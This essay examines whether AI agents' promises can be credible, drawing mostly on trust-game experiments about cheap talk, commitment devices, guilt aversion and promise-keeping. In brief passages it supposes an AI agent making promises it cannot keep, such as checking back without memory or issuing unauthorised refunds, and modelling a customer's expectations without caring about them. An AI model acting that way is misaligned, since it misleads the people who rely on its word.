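# Whether AI agents' promises can be made credible to humans and to other agents

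## What makes a promise credible

A promise is a statement that commits the speaker, the promisor, to do something for the listener, the promisee. Promises let the promisee act before the promisor has performed. A tenant moves out because the landlord has promised to return the deposit, and a shop orders stock because a customer has promised to collect it. The law enforces some promises, but many others depend on the promisor alone. The promisee then has to judge whether the promise is credible, meaning whether there is good reason to expect the promisor to keep it.

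AI agents now make promises too. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that pursues tasks by taking actions as well as producing text. It acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Chatbots built on language models already serve as negotiation counterparts, financial advisers and customer-service representatives (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026, *Playing Against the Machine*), and all of these jobs commonly involve making promises.

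In one laboratory experiment, people chatted with GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, and then played a game against it. In each round, both players chose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each got 30; if both defected, each got 17. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the other player got nothing. During the chat, the model could tell its human partner that it would cooperate, but the rules didn't require it to do so.

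When people make each other promises of this kind, their behaviour changes, often by a lot, even though there is an argument for ignoring such promises. Sending the promise doesn't reduce the player's payoff, and defecting on a partner who trusts it adds 7 in that round. A player that cares only about its own payoff would therefore send the same promise whether or not it meant to keep it. On that reasoning, the promise carries no information and a sensible partner ignores it.

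The prospect of future rounds is part of the explanation in this game. After every round there was an 80% chance of another, so a match lasted five rounds on average. Against a partner who answers any defection by defecting for good, keeping the promise brings 30 a round for five rounds, or 150, while breaking it at once brings 37 and then 17 a round for about four rounds, or 105. Even a selfish player would therefore keep its word, and the chat mainly helps the two sides settle on a pattern that already suits them both. Testing whether a promise has any effect on its own requires a game with no future rounds.

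### A game with one promise in it

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) used a trust game, in which one player decides whether to rely on another, who can then reward or exploit that reliance. Two strangers, A and B, play once. A chooses whether to stay out or go in. If A goes in, B chooses whether to roll a six-sided die. The payoffs are in dollars.

| A's choice | B's choice | A gets | B gets |
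|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | (makes no difference) | 5 | 5 |
| Go in | Don't roll | 0 | 14 |
| Go in | Roll | 12 with probability 5/6, otherwise 0 | 10 |

The numbers represent a small business partnership in which A funds a project and pays B a wage of 14. B can make an effort, which costs B 4, or take the wage and do nothing. The project usually succeeds if B makes the effort, but not always, and A sees only the outcome.

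If B rolls, A can expect 5/6 × 12 = 10. If B rolls with probability *p*, going in is worth 10*p* to A on average, while staying out guarantees 5. A should therefore go in only if B is at least 50% likely to roll, assuming A is neutral about risk. A cautious A would want better odds. The threshold also depends on what A gives up by going in. In another version that Charness and Dufwenberg ran, staying out paid each player 7, so A would need B to be at least 70% likely to roll.

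Once A is in, B gets 10 by rolling and 14 by not rolling, so a selfish B who has promised to roll will break the promise to gain 4. This lowers A's expected payoff by 10 and the pair's combined expected payoff by 6. A anticipates this and stays out, so each gets 5 instead of an expected 10.

Without the die, A's payoff would reveal B's choice. With it, an A who gets nothing can't tell whether B broke the promise or kept it and rolled a 1. Suppose A was 90% confident beforehand that B would roll. The probability of an unlucky roll was then 0.9 × 1/6 = 0.15, and the probability that B refused to roll was 0.10, so even after getting nothing, A should think there is a 60% chance that B kept the promise. If A was only 50% confident beforehand, that chance is one in seven. A payoff of 12 proves that B rolled, so a B who keeps the promise has a five in six chance of being vindicated. The experimenters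 never told A what B had chosen, so a B who broke a promise didn't have to fear retaliation or certain exposure.

### Cheap talk

Now suppose B can send A a note before A decides, saying "I will roll." Economists call a message like this cheap talk, because sending it doesn't change anyone's payoffs or options. Cheap talk can still be true and useful. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gave the idea its standard mathematical form in 1982. They studied a speaker who knows something and a listener who must act on it, and showed that the speaker can convey fairly precise information when their interests agree closely, but only vaguer information as their interests diverge, and eventually none. In their best-known example, the speaker always wants the listener to choose a value that is higher than the listener's best choice by a fixed amount. Once that amount reaches a quarter of the range of possible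 values, the speaker can convey nothing.

The speaker in Crawford and Sobel's model reports a fact. For statements about what the speaker will do, Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin's 1996 survey of cheap talk offers two tests. The first is whether the speaker would want to carry out the announced plan if the listener believed it. The second is whether the speaker would want the listener to believe the announcement only when it was true. Two friends arranging where to meet pass both easily. If I say I will be at the station and you believe me, I will want to go there, and if I am going somewhere else, I have no reason to want you to believe it.

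B's note fails both tests. If A believes it and comes in, B does better by not rolling. B also wants A to believe it whether or not B plans to roll, because if A comes in, B gets 10 by being honest and 14 by being dishonest, but only 5 if A stays out. Charness and Dufwenberg therefore take it as obvious that the note should have no effect between selfish players, and staying out remains the game's only solution.

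Evolutionary models support a similar conclusion. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, a study of how strategies spread through populations, finds that non-binding messages cannot sustain cooperation by themselves when anonymous players mix freely. Cooperation emerges when the messages are combined with a structured population.

The argument that the note has no effect assumes that B cares only about money, and Charness and Dufwenberg built their experiment around this assumption. If B also minds letting A down, a note that raises A's hopes makes it more unpleasant for B to disappoint them. B's ranking of the two choices can then change even though the dollar amounts in the table stay the same. In the experiment, promises did make B more likely to roll.

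### Schelling's answer: give something up

An older approach makes a promise credible by changing the promisor's situation rather than the promisor's feelings. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that a person can gain by having fewer options. An army that burns the bridge behind it makes its threat to stand and fight believable, because it can no longer retreat. Schelling applied the same reasoning to promises. One of a corporation's legal privileges is the right to be sued, which gives it the power to make a credible promise. A company that nobody can sue has trouble borrowing money or signing a contract, because its lenders and partners know that it can walk away.

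Schelling gives the example of a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to release his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would promise silence, but would want to break that promise once free. Both want the promise to be binding, but neither can make it so just by talking. Schelling suggested that the victim confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper could reveal it if the victim went to the police.

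A commitment device is an arrangement that makes breaking a promise impossible or leaves the promiser worse off for breaking it. In the trust game, B would need one that takes away more than 4 for not rolling. A contract with a penalty clause could do this, but only if someone can establish whether B rolled, and the game hides that from A.

The difference between the two lines of thought matters for AI agents because a dislike of letting people down works only if the promisor has that dislike. A commitment device works whatever goes on inside the promisor, as long as the promisor responds to the penalty or the device physically stops it from breaking the promise.

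### How much talk changes what people do

Experimenters have been measuring how far people's behavior departs from the selfish prediction since the 1950s. They have mostly used social dilemmas, which are games in which each player does better by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates. Several researchers have published meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments into an average effect.

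When players in social dilemma experiments can meet and talk, cooperation rises by an average of 40 percentage points, according to *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015). That estimate draws on an early landmark, *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995), which covers experiments from 1958 to 1992, and on a later review by the psychologist Daniel Balliet.

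Later meta-analyses report the gain as a standardised difference, *d*, which is the gap between average cooperation with and without communication, divided by the spread among participants. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 effect sizes and found *d* = 1.01. If cooperation followed a bell curve, the average participant who could talk would be more cooperative than about 84% of those who could not. Face-to-face discussion raised cooperation much more (*d* = 1.21) than written messages did (*d* = 0.46). Communication also raised cooperation more in larger groups than in smaller ones.

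*Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024), the most recent and by far the largest of these reviews, gives a lower figure. It covers six decades of experiments with 229,528 participants. For experiments that directly compared communication with no communication, its supplement reports *d* = 0.46 (95% CI 0.34 to 0.59), based on 191 effects from 76 studies. This nearly matches Balliet's earlier figure for written messages. AI agents make most of their promises in text, so a figure near 0.46 is the better human benchmark for them in any case. Communication also compared well with material incentives: the average effect was 0.60 for letting players punish each other and 0.46 for letting them reward each other, though these averages come from different sets of experiments.

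In the supplement, the range where a new study's effect should fall is −0.69 to 1.62, so talk helps on average but in some settings does nothing or even harm. The supplement also shows that talk raised cooperation more where the players' interests conflicted more, the opposite of what Crawford and Sobel's reasoning would suggest. This may be because people already cooperate more when their interests conflict less, which leaves talk less room to help. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that talk works only by helping people coordinate on what they already wanted to do.

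Besides making promises, people who talk also size each other up and perhaps come to like each other. An experiment by He and colleagues separated these effects in a prisoner's dilemma that pairs of participants in Amsterdam played only once. Defecting gained a player 4 whatever the other did, the same temptation that B faces in the trust game. When participants chose before meeting their partner, 21% cooperated. Letting them first see each other in silence for ten seconds barely changed the rate. Two minutes of conversation raised it to 43%, even though participants could not make promises, because they were barred from saying anything that either choice would turn into a lie. Without that restriction, the rate was 77%.

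The freedom to promise added 34 percentage points in a game with no second round. Only part of that increase came from people feeling bound by their word. Most participants kept their promises, so a promise was good evidence about the partner, and many people are willing to cooperate once they expect the other side to. Using participants' stated beliefs about their partners, He and colleagues attributed about 74% of the 56-point gap to people recognising what kind of partner they had, and 26% to commitment. This split is an estimate that relies on beliefs participants had no financial reason to report carefully, but it suggests that much of a promise's value lies in what the promisee learns from it.

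### Ability, reason and evidence

A credible promise must meet three conditions. The promisor must be able to keep it. The promisor must also either have a reason to keep it that outweighs the gain from breaking it, or be constrained to keep it. And the promisee must have evidence that the first two conditions are met.

Trust game experiments with humans seldom need to discuss whether B is able to keep a promise, because any B can roll a die. But an AI agent may make promises it is unable to keep, such as promising to check back tomorrow when it will have no memory of the conversation by then, or promising a refund that its principal has given it no power to issue.

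The reason or constraint has to be worth more than 4 to B. It might be guilt, a distaste for lying, the prospect of future business or a penalty, and it doesn't matter to A which.

Doubts about ability and doubts about motive compound. Suppose A thinks there is a 70% chance that B is able to roll and a 70% chance that B, if able, has enough reason to. The chance that B will roll is then only 49%, so A should stay out.

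An honest promisor can still fail for lack of evidence. A acts on what A has grounds to believe, so a B who intends to roll but cannot show it ends up with 5, the same as a B known to be a cheat. In the study by He and colleagues, participants saw and heard their partners for two minutes and could predict their choices to some extent. A person reading a chatbot's message has no face or voice to judge, and another AI agent may have only the text.

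## Keeping a promise to avoid disappointing someone

B's note can change what B does if B dislikes letting A down. Economists call this dislike guilt aversion. A guilt-averse person feels worse the further others end up below what that person believes they expected. Suppose B writes "I will roll", A becomes more confident that B will, and B realises this. Taking the 14 would now disappoint A more than it would have without the note, so B would feel worse about taking it and may prefer to roll.

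The explanation depends on a second-order belief, which is one person's belief about what another expects. B has to guess what A expects. If A ignores the note but B thinks A believed it, B feels as guilty about not rolling as if A had believed it.

### The arithmetic of guilt

Charness and Dufwenberg put this into a formula. Let *t* be the probability that, in B's estimate, A puts on B rolling. A roll is worth 10 to A on average, so B believes that A expects 10*t*. If B doesn't roll, A gets nothing and ends up 10*t* short. B's guilt is that shortfall multiplied by *g*, B's sensitivity to guilt:

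guilt from not rolling = *g* × 10*t*

If B would pay *g* dollars to spare A one dollar of disappointment, not rolling is worth 14 − 10*gt* to B and rolling is worth 10. B therefore keeps the promise when 10*gt* is at least 4. In this version, an unlucky roll doesn't reduce B's 10, because B did what A was hoping for.

If B thinks A is 50% confident, A expects 5, and B rolls only if *g* is at least 0.8. If B thinks A is 80% confident, A expects 8, and B rolls only if *g* is at least 0.5. A promise that raises *t* from 0.5 to 0.8 changes the choice of every B whose *g* lies between 0.5 and 0.8. It makes no difference to a B with a *g* of 0.9, who would have rolled anyway, or to a B with a *g* of 0.3, who wouldn't roll even if convinced that A was certain of it, because *g* would still have to be at least 0.4.

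The same B can keep a promise to one person and break it to another, and is more likely to break it if the other person seems sceptical. If B's *g* is 0.6, B rolls only if *t* is at least two thirds. B therefore rolls if B thinks A has taken the note seriously, and doesn't if B thinks A has dismissed it, so A's view of the note proves right as long as B guesses it correctly.

In 1989, John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological game theory, which covers games where a player's feelings about an outcome depend on beliefs like these.

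The note doesn't have the same effect if B has a different unselfish motive. If B wants a fair split, B knows how each choice affects the split with or without a note. If B wants to repay kindness, a believed promise might even make B less willing to roll, because A does B less of a favour by going in expecting to profit than by going in expecting nothing.

### What happened when B could write a note

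Charness and Dufwenberg ran the game at the University of California, Santa Barbara, with 230 pairs in five versions. In three versions, one player could send the other a handwritten message saying anything. Each B chose whether to roll before learning whether A had gone in, so the researchers have a decision from every B.

| Version | A goes in | B rolls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying out pays 5, no messages | 56% | 44% | 20% |
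| Staying out pays 5, B writes | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| Staying out pays 5, A writes | 67% | 39% | 26% |
| Staying out pays 7, no messages | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| Staying out pays 7, B writes | 47% | 49% | 31% |

The share of Bs who rolled rose by more than 20 percentage points when B could write to A, whichever amount A gave up by going in, but it didn't rise when A could write to B.

The researchers sorted Bs' notes into promises and what they called empty talk. One B wrote "Choose In and I will Roll You have my word" and then didn't roll. Another wrote about having run out of clean underwear, promised nothing, and rolled. In the two versions where B could write, 79% of the Bs who promised rolled, compared with 33% of those who didn't promise.

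That gap overstates the effect of promising, because Bs chose whether to promise, and those who already meant to roll had more reason to promise. When staying out paid 7, only 16% of the Bs who could have promised but didn't rolled, compared with 25% of the Bs who had no chance to write. This is what one would expect if the more cooperative Bs had chosen to promise. The comparison between versions is safer, because the experimenters decided who could write.

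To test whether guilt was responsible, Charness and Dufwenberg measured *t*. After everyone had chosen, they asked each A to guess what share of Bs had rolled, and each B to guess the average guess of the As who had gone in. A guess within five percentage points earned $5. In all five versions, the Bs who rolled gave higher guesses than those who didn't. When staying out paid $5 and there were no messages, the Bs who rolled guessed 54% on average and the others 40%. When B could write to A, the averages were 73% and 45%.

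Letting B write also raised Bs' average guess, from 46% to 64% when staying out paid 5. For a B with the average guess, this would lower the *g* needed for rolling from 0.87 to 0.63. If every B had made the average guess, guilt could explain the whole 22-point rise in rolling only if about a fifth of all Bs had a *g* between those two values. That is a large share for such a narrow range, though this check is rough because Bs' actual guesses varied.

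The versions in which staying out paid 7 fit the guilt explanation less well. Bs rolled less often in them than when staying out paid 5. An A who gives up a sure 7 needs more confidence in B than one who gives up a sure 5, so Bs who worked this out would expect to feel guiltier and would roll more often. But Bs' guesses about A's confidence were no higher in the 7 versions, so they evidently didn't infer much from what A was giving up.

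### Who else might B be trying not to disappoint?

The experimenters could trace each choice to a person through an identification number, so B might have kept the promise in order to look decent to them rather than to avoid disappointing A. A double-blind procedure removes this motive by preventing the experimenters from learning who chose what.

Deck, Servátka and Tucker (2011), in *Comment on 'Promises and Partnership'*, added a double-blind procedure to the game. They called their data "statistically indistinguishable" from Charness and Dufwenberg's and concluded that the motive for keeping promises was internal. They revised this reading in *Do People Keep Socially Unverifiable Promises?* (2011), reporting no evidence that communication raised cooperation under the double-blind procedure, partly because cooperation was already high without it. They added sessions with the ordinary, single-blind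 procedure for comparison. The published article, *An examination of the effect of messages on cooperation* (2013), reports no effect of messages under either procedure. Imprecise data can be compatible with both the effect found earlier and no effect, which may be why the first reading looked reasonable.

The double-blind test therefore can't show whether promises still affect behavior without an audience, because messages had no effect in these experiments even with one. The test also failed to reproduce the original benefit of communication, but this is only weak evidence against that benefit if cooperation was already too high to rise much.

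*Teams Promise But Do Not Deliver* (Nielsen, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) later did reproduce the effect, finding that non-binding promises raised cooperation among individuals in a trust game with hidden actions. Two-person teams promised as often as individuals but consistently broke their promises. When the two members of a team couldn't talk to each other, they kept their promises more often than individuals did, which suggests that talking with a teammate can lead people to break promises they would have kept on their own.

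### Promises somebody else has written

In the first experiment, Bs who made promises chose their own words. Charness and Dufwenberg (2008), in *Broken Promises*, tested whether this mattered by running the game with 48 new pairs and giving each B two sheets of paper, one blank and one with the sentence "I promise to choose Roll". B put one of them in an envelope for A.

| | No messages | Pre-printed promise available | B writes freely |
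|---|---|---|---|
| A goes in | 56% | 52% | 74% |
| B rolls | 44% | 58% | 67% |
| A goes in after a promise | | 56% | 92% |
| B rolls after promising | | 61% | 75% |

The pre-printed promise did not make A players more willing to go in. On average, A players who received it put the chance that B would roll at 50%, compared with 48% for those who received the blank sheet and 66% for those who received a promise in B's own words. B players rolled somewhat more often when they had the printed sheet than when they could not communicate, but with so few pairs the difference could easily be chance.

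One reason may be that the printed promise was too easy to send. In this version 85% of Bs promised, compared with 57% of those who had to think of and write the promise themselves. When nearly everyone sends the same sentence, the recipient learns little about the sender. The comparison is also flawed because the new instructions stated in writing that the promise wasn't binding, while in the original sessions the experimenters typically said so only when answering questions aloud. The written reminder may have made As warier.

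Guilt aversion is consistent with the result, because if the printed sentence doesn't raise A's expectation, and B knows this, B has no extra guilt to fear. But it would also have been consistent with the opposite result, since the theory doesn't specify which messages people will believe. It does firmly predict that B's choice depends on what B believes A expects. This link was weaker with printed promises than with free messages. With printed promises, Bs who rolled guessed on average that A's expectation was 59%, and those who didn't guessed 51%.

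### Do beliefs drive choices, or choices beliefs?

Even a strong link between B's guess and B's choice doesn't prove that one causes the other. People tend to assume that others think and act as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. A B who rolls out of simple generosity may suppose that most Bs roll and that As know it, and so give a high number when asked what As expect. A selfish B will reason the same way to a low number. The two kinds of B then differ in both their choices and their guesses, although neither cares what A expects. Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledged that their design couldn't rule this out. They also asked for B's guess only after B had chosen.

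The obvious remedy is to tell B what A expects instead of asking B to guess. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues did this in three experiments in Sweden and Norway, reported in *Testing Guilt Aversion* (working paper 2007, journal version 2010). In one experiment, 44 pairs in Bergen played the running example without messages, for Norwegian kroner. Each A chose whether to go in and then guessed what share of Bs would roll, with a reward for accuracy. The experimenters showed this guess to the paired B before B chose.

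If A had known that B would see the guess, A might have inflated it to make B feel guilty. So the experimenters didn't tell A, and they told B that A hadn't known. B's information about A's expectation came from A, so B's own plans couldn't distort it.

The link between the guess and the choice disappeared. Bs who rolled had seen an average guess of 42%, compared with 46% for those who didn't. The correlation was −0.07, whereas guilt aversion would make it clearly positive. The Bs were not unusually selfish, since 61% of them rolled.

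Forty-four pairs are too few to exclude a modest effect, but the other two experiments also found correlations near zero. In one, 84 people in Stockholm decided how much of 120 kronor to share with a stranger after seeing what the stranger expected people to give. The correlation between the expected and actual amounts was −0.08. In the other, 88 people in Bergen decided how much of an investor's multiplied stake to return, and the corresponding correlation was 0.09. Pooling all three experiments gives a correlation of about −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.14 to 0.13. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that guilt aversion seemed unimportant in their games and that false consensus might explain the earlier findings.

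However, none of their participants had made a promise. B learned A's expectation from a number on a form and had done nothing to cause it. The experiments are strong evidence that people don't automatically live up to a stranger's expectations, but they don't show how people treat expectations they created themselves.

### Changing the expectation while the promise stays the same

To answer that, an experimenter needs Bs who have made the same promise but face As with different expectations. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, created this situation by making it uncertain whether B would be able to keep the promise. Their 280 participants, all students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played eight paid rounds, each with a new partner. In terms of the running example, a round went as follows.

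1. B sends A a free-form message, which may contain a promise.
2. A stays out, which pays each of them 2, or goes in.
3. A random draw selects a reliable or an unreliable device, and both players learn which. With the reliable device, B has a 5/6 chance of being able to give A anything. With the unreliable one, the chance is 1/6.
4. B alone learns whether giving is possible. If it is, B can give A 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12, and each step up costs B 1.

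If A is sure that B will give the full 12 when able, A expects 5/6 × 12 = 10 with the reliable device and 1/6 × 12 = 2 with the unreliable one. B wrote the message before the draw, so the promise is the same in both cases, and B knows by the last step that giving is possible. If B gives more with the reliable device, the most likely reason is that A expects more.

Each B decided for both devices before learning which one applied, so the researchers could compare the same person, bound by the same message, facing two expectations. The dollar amounts below are for rounds in which B had made a promise.

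| After a promise | Reliable device | Unreliable device |
|---|---|---|
| What B believed A expected | 7.18 | 1.28 |
| What A did expect | 3.40 | 0.58 |
| What B gave when able | 7.08 | 6.48 |

Bs gave 60 cents more when A expected more, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. When B had sent empty talk or no message, the differences were smaller and not statistically significant.

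The effect is real but small. Bs believed that A expected $5.90 more with the reliable device, and they gave 60 cents more, or about ten cents for each extra dollar they thought A expected. With the unreliable device, Bs gave on average about five times what they thought A expected, so fear of giving less than A expected can't explain most of their generosity.

The experiment may understate the effect of guilt, though. The device changes how much money A expects, but has much less effect on whether A trusts B to keep the promise if able. If B mainly dislikes betraying that trust, B would behave almost identically with both devices, and Ederer and Stremitzer acknowledge that guilt could work this way. The experiment could also overstate the effect, because people who answer the same question for both devices may feel they ought to give different answers. This is less of a worry because Mischkowski,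 Stone and Stremitzer (2019), in *Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation*, obtained similar results with each participant facing only one condition. They also found that people feel a duty to keep promises whatever the promisee expects. This is close to the rival explanation that people keep their word for its own sake, which the economist Christoph Vanberg tested in a 2008 experiment.

### Guilt that a promise switches on

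Ederer and Stremitzer reconcile their result with that of Ellingsen and colleagues through what they call conditional guilt aversion. On this account, people mind disappointing an expectation only if their own promise supports it. In the running example, the formula gains one term:

guilt from not rolling = *m* × *g* × 10*t*

Here *m* is 1 if B has promised to roll and 0 otherwise. If B has promised, guilt grows with A's expectation, as Ederer and Stremitzer observed. If not, guilt is zero whatever A expects, as Ellingsen and colleagues observed. A promise now both raises *t* and makes B's guilt depend on it. If B has a *g* of 0.6 and thinks A is 80% confident, B's guilt from not rolling is 4.8 after a promise and zero without one.

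The likely reason is that someone who makes a promise has caused the other person's expectation and can be blamed for it. Common law makes a similar distinction. Under promissory estoppel, a person who has relied on another to their detriment has a claim only if the other's promise induced the reliance.

One result in Charness and Dufwenberg's data points the same way. When A rather than B wrote the message, Bs' average guess about A's confidence was about 58%, compared with 46% when nobody wrote, though B had said nothing to raise it. Simple guilt aversion predicts that more Bs would roll, but slightly fewer did.

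The evidence for the *m* in the formula is still weaker than the evidence that expectations matter after a promise. Ederer and Stremitzer assigned the devices at random, but B chose whether to promise. They acknowledge that people who make promises may simply care more about others' expectations, with or without a promise. The difference between the devices was also about half as large after empty talk as after a promise, and the data can't clearly distinguish these two effects, so guilt without a promise may be weak rather than absent.

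### What guilt aversion asks of a promisor

Guilt can lead a promisor to keep a promise only if the promisor has some estimate, even an inaccurate one, of what the promisee expects. After a promise in Ederer and Stremitzer's experiment, promisors thought that promisees expected about twice as much as they really did, and to the extent that guilt moved the promisors, the mistake benefited the promisees. A promisor who underestimates the expectation will feel too little guilt, and one who can't tell that a promise has raised it will feel no more guilt than before.

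The promisor also needs to put enough weight, *g*, on not disappointing that expectation. A good swindler knows very well what the victim expects, but has a *g* of zero and uses that knowledge to exploit the victim. An AI agent might likewise predict a customer's expectations well without having anything that corresponds to *g*. If guilt affects behaviour only after a promise, the promisor must also recognise the promise as its own.

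People differ widely in this weight. Ederer and Stremitzer estimated it for 104 participants whom they observed both with and without a promise. Just under half showed no guilt aversion. About a quarter gave enough to match what they thought the other person expected, and the rest were in between. These estimates are probably too high, because they count any extra generosity after a promise as guilt, including any that came from a wish to keep one's word.

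If A knew nothing about B except that B came from this group, the chance of B rolling would be only slightly above 50%, even if everyone with some guilt aversion rolled. That barely justifies giving up 5 and doesn't justify giving up 7. In Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment, between 75% and 83% of the Bs who promised to roll did so, so guilt probably wasn't their only reason.

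## Keeping one's word for its own sake, and the cost of lying

Someone who has promised to water a neighbour's plants may do it even if the neighbour has forgotten the promise and wouldn't notice a few dead leaves. Guilt aversion can't easily explain this, because the neighbour no longer expects the plants to be watered. A rival explanation is that people dislike breaking their word, whatever the other person expects.

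In the running example, let *k* be the number of dollars B would pay to avoid breaking a promise. Once B has promised to roll, not rolling is worth 14 − *k* to B and rolling is worth 10, so B keeps the promise when *k* is at least 4. B's choice no longer depends on A's expectation, *t*. If B hasn't promised to roll, *k* doesn't apply and B takes the 14.

### Where the two explanations part

A promise usually both commits B and raises A's expectation, so both explanations predict that promising makes B more likely to roll. Their predictions differ when B's commitment or A's expectation changes without the other. The table compares a B with a guilt sensitivity *g* of 0.6, whose guilt is 0.6 × 10*t*, with another B who feels no guilt but has a *k* of 5.

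| Situation | Guilt-averse B | B who dislikes breaking promises |
|---|---|---|
| B promised and thinks A is 80% confident | Guilt 4.8, rolls | Cost 5, rolls |
| B promised and thinks A is 20% confident | Guilt 1.2, doesn't roll | Cost 5, rolls |
| B didn't promise and thinks A is 80% confident | Guilt 4.8, rolls | Cost 0, doesn't roll |

Ederer and Stremitzer's unreliable device came close to the conditions in the second row, and their promisors remained generous. The third row is harder to produce in a laboratory because A has to be confident that B will roll, B has to know that A is confident, and A's confidence can't come from anything B said.

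### Switching partners after the promise

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, produced it by having A receive the promise from someone other than B. The 192 participants were students in Jena, Germany. B had the same choice as in the running example, in euros instead of dollars, but A could not stay out. Each round went as follows.

1. Two participants sent each other two short messages apiece, not yet knowing which of them would be A and which B.
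2. The computer assigned the roles at random.
3. In half of the pairs, B got a new A, who had been chatting with someone else. B learned of the switch and could read the new A's earlier chat. A didn't learn of it.
4. B chose whether to roll while A guessed what B would do. B then guessed A's guess.

A knew only that there was a 50% chance of a switch, so A's confidence could depend on whether A had received a promise but not on who had made it. B knew this too. After a switch, Bs almost always looked up what their new partner had been told.

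Participants played eight rounds and never met the same person twice. Promises appeared in 79% of participants' messages. In the table, B's estimate of A's confidence runs from 0 (certain that B won't roll) to 1 (certain that B will).

| B's own message | The A whom B faced | B rolls | B's estimate of A's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Same A | 73% | 0.80 |
| Promise | New A, promised a roll by someone else | 54% | 0.76 |
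| Promise | New A, promised nothing | 52% | 0.62 |
| No promise | Same A | 52% | 0.60 |
| No promise | New A, promised a roll by someone else | 54% | 0.70 |
| No promise | New A, promised nothing | 56% | 0.58 |

The main test compares the first two rows. Both groups of Bs had promised to roll, and both were paired with an A who had received such a promise. Their estimates of A's confidence didn't differ significantly, so simple guilt aversion predicts equal rates of rolling. But 73% rolled when paired with the A they had promised, and only 54% when someone else had made the promise to that A.

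The second and third rows provide another test of guilt aversion. Bs with a new partner thought that partner was more confident of a roll if someone else had promised one, 0.76 against 0.62, but they were hardly more likely to roll. Vanberg concluded that people prefer to keep promises for their own sake.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how many people the preference affects. If having promised A never makes anyone less willing to roll for A, then about 54% of the promisors would have rolled anyway, 19% rolled because the promise was their own, and 27% broke their promise. If A had to choose whether to go in, a 73% chance of a roll would make going in clearly worthwhile when staying out pays 5, but only just worthwhile when it pays 7.

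The chat alone doesn't seem to have had much effect. Bs who kept their partner had also chatted with that partner and might have liked them better as a result, but Bs who had chatted without promising rolled for the same partner only 52% of the time.

The experiment does not rule out Ederer and Stremitzer's conditional guilt aversion. After a switch, B has made no promise to the new partner, so their account also predicts less rolling. Vanberg notes that the preference for keeping one's word may itself work through guilt. The remaining disagreement would then be whether disappointing an expectation or breaking an obligation triggers the guilt.

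### Changing the promise and the expectation together

Vanberg's Bs who kept their partner all faced similar expectations, so the experiment can't show whether those expectations mattered to them. *Promises, Expectations & Causation* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2018) addressed this by varying the chance of a switch. It was 25% in some rounds and 75% in others, and participants learned which only after they had finished chatting. An A who has received a promise should trust it more if the B who made it will probably be the one to decide. Participants in role A did trust promises more when a switch was unlikely, and Bs who had promised anticipated this. Among those Bs who kept their partner, the average estimate of A's confidence was 0.80 when switches were unlikely and 0.65 when they were likely.

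| | Switch unlikely, A more confident | Switch likely, A less confident |
|---|---|---|
| B rolls for the A whom B promised | 51% | 58% |
| B, having promised someone else, rolls for a new A who holds another person's promise | 47% | 28% |

The top row doesn't support guilt aversion. Bs kept their own promises slightly less often when A expected more, although the difference could be due to chance. The right-hand column repeats Vanberg's finding with a larger gap, 58% against 28%. In the left-hand column the gap nearly disappears, which a fixed *k* doesn't predict.

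The bottom row is odd too, since Bs seem to have responded to A's expectation only when the promise wasn't theirs. The 47% comes from only 47 decisions, and the large gap in the right-hand column appeared only in the second half of the experiment, so the details may not be reliable. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues note that a person may care both about keeping a promise and about the expectations it has raised.

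### A promise or an agreement?

In both experiments, either participant might turn out to be B, and each could write "I'll roll if you will." Their agreements were often closer to bargains than to promises. In the trust game, only B can promise to roll, and A has nothing comparable to offer in return. People may feel bound by a bargain in a way they don't by a one-sided note.

A 2019 experiment tested this with students in Rome, who played the original trust game with partner switching added. B sent A a single note, A chose to go in or stay out, and half of the As then switched partners without knowing it. The experiment had 226 participants and ten rounds. The figures are for Bs who had promised to roll and faced an A who had gone in.

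| The A whom B faced | B rolls | B's estimate of A's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same A | 74% | 70% |
| New A, promised a roll by someone else | 70% | 67% |
| New A, promised nothing | 59% | 54% |

This is nearly the reverse of Vanberg's result. Bs honoured a stranger's promise about as often as their own, and they rolled significantly less often for an A who had received no promise and so expected less. Guilt aversion predicts both findings, and a preference for keeping one's own word predicts neither.

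The bargain explanation fits both sets of results, but it was proposed after the results were known, and the experiments differ in other ways. In Vanberg's game, for example, B might consider whether A would have rolled if the roles had been reversed, and repay A accordingly. That question doesn't arise in the trust game, where A never has the chance to roll. The Rome result does show that Vanberg's 19-point gap doesn't apply to every promise. A shop's promise to deliver by Friday resembles B's note, while two negotiators who each make a promise are closer to Vanberg's chatting pairs.

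### Lying about facts

If people dislike breaking their word, they may dislike lying in general. Uri Gneezy's 2005 experiment tested this with statements of fact. One player knew how much each of two options would pay both players. The other player had to choose an option without knowing the payoffs. The informed player sent a message stating which option would earn the other player more, and could lie. About 80% of the players who received a message followed it.

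To separate a dislike of lying from a dislike of taking other people's money, Gneezy ran a second version in which the informed player picked the option instead of sending a message. That choice took effect 80% of the time, to match the chance that a listener would follow a message.

| Gain from lying | Listener's loss | Lied | Took the same money without having to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
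| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 91% |

In every row, people were much more willing to take the money when it didn't require a lie. People also lied half as often for the same $1 gain when the lie cost the listener $10 instead of $1, so a fixed aversion to lying can't be the only thing holding them back.

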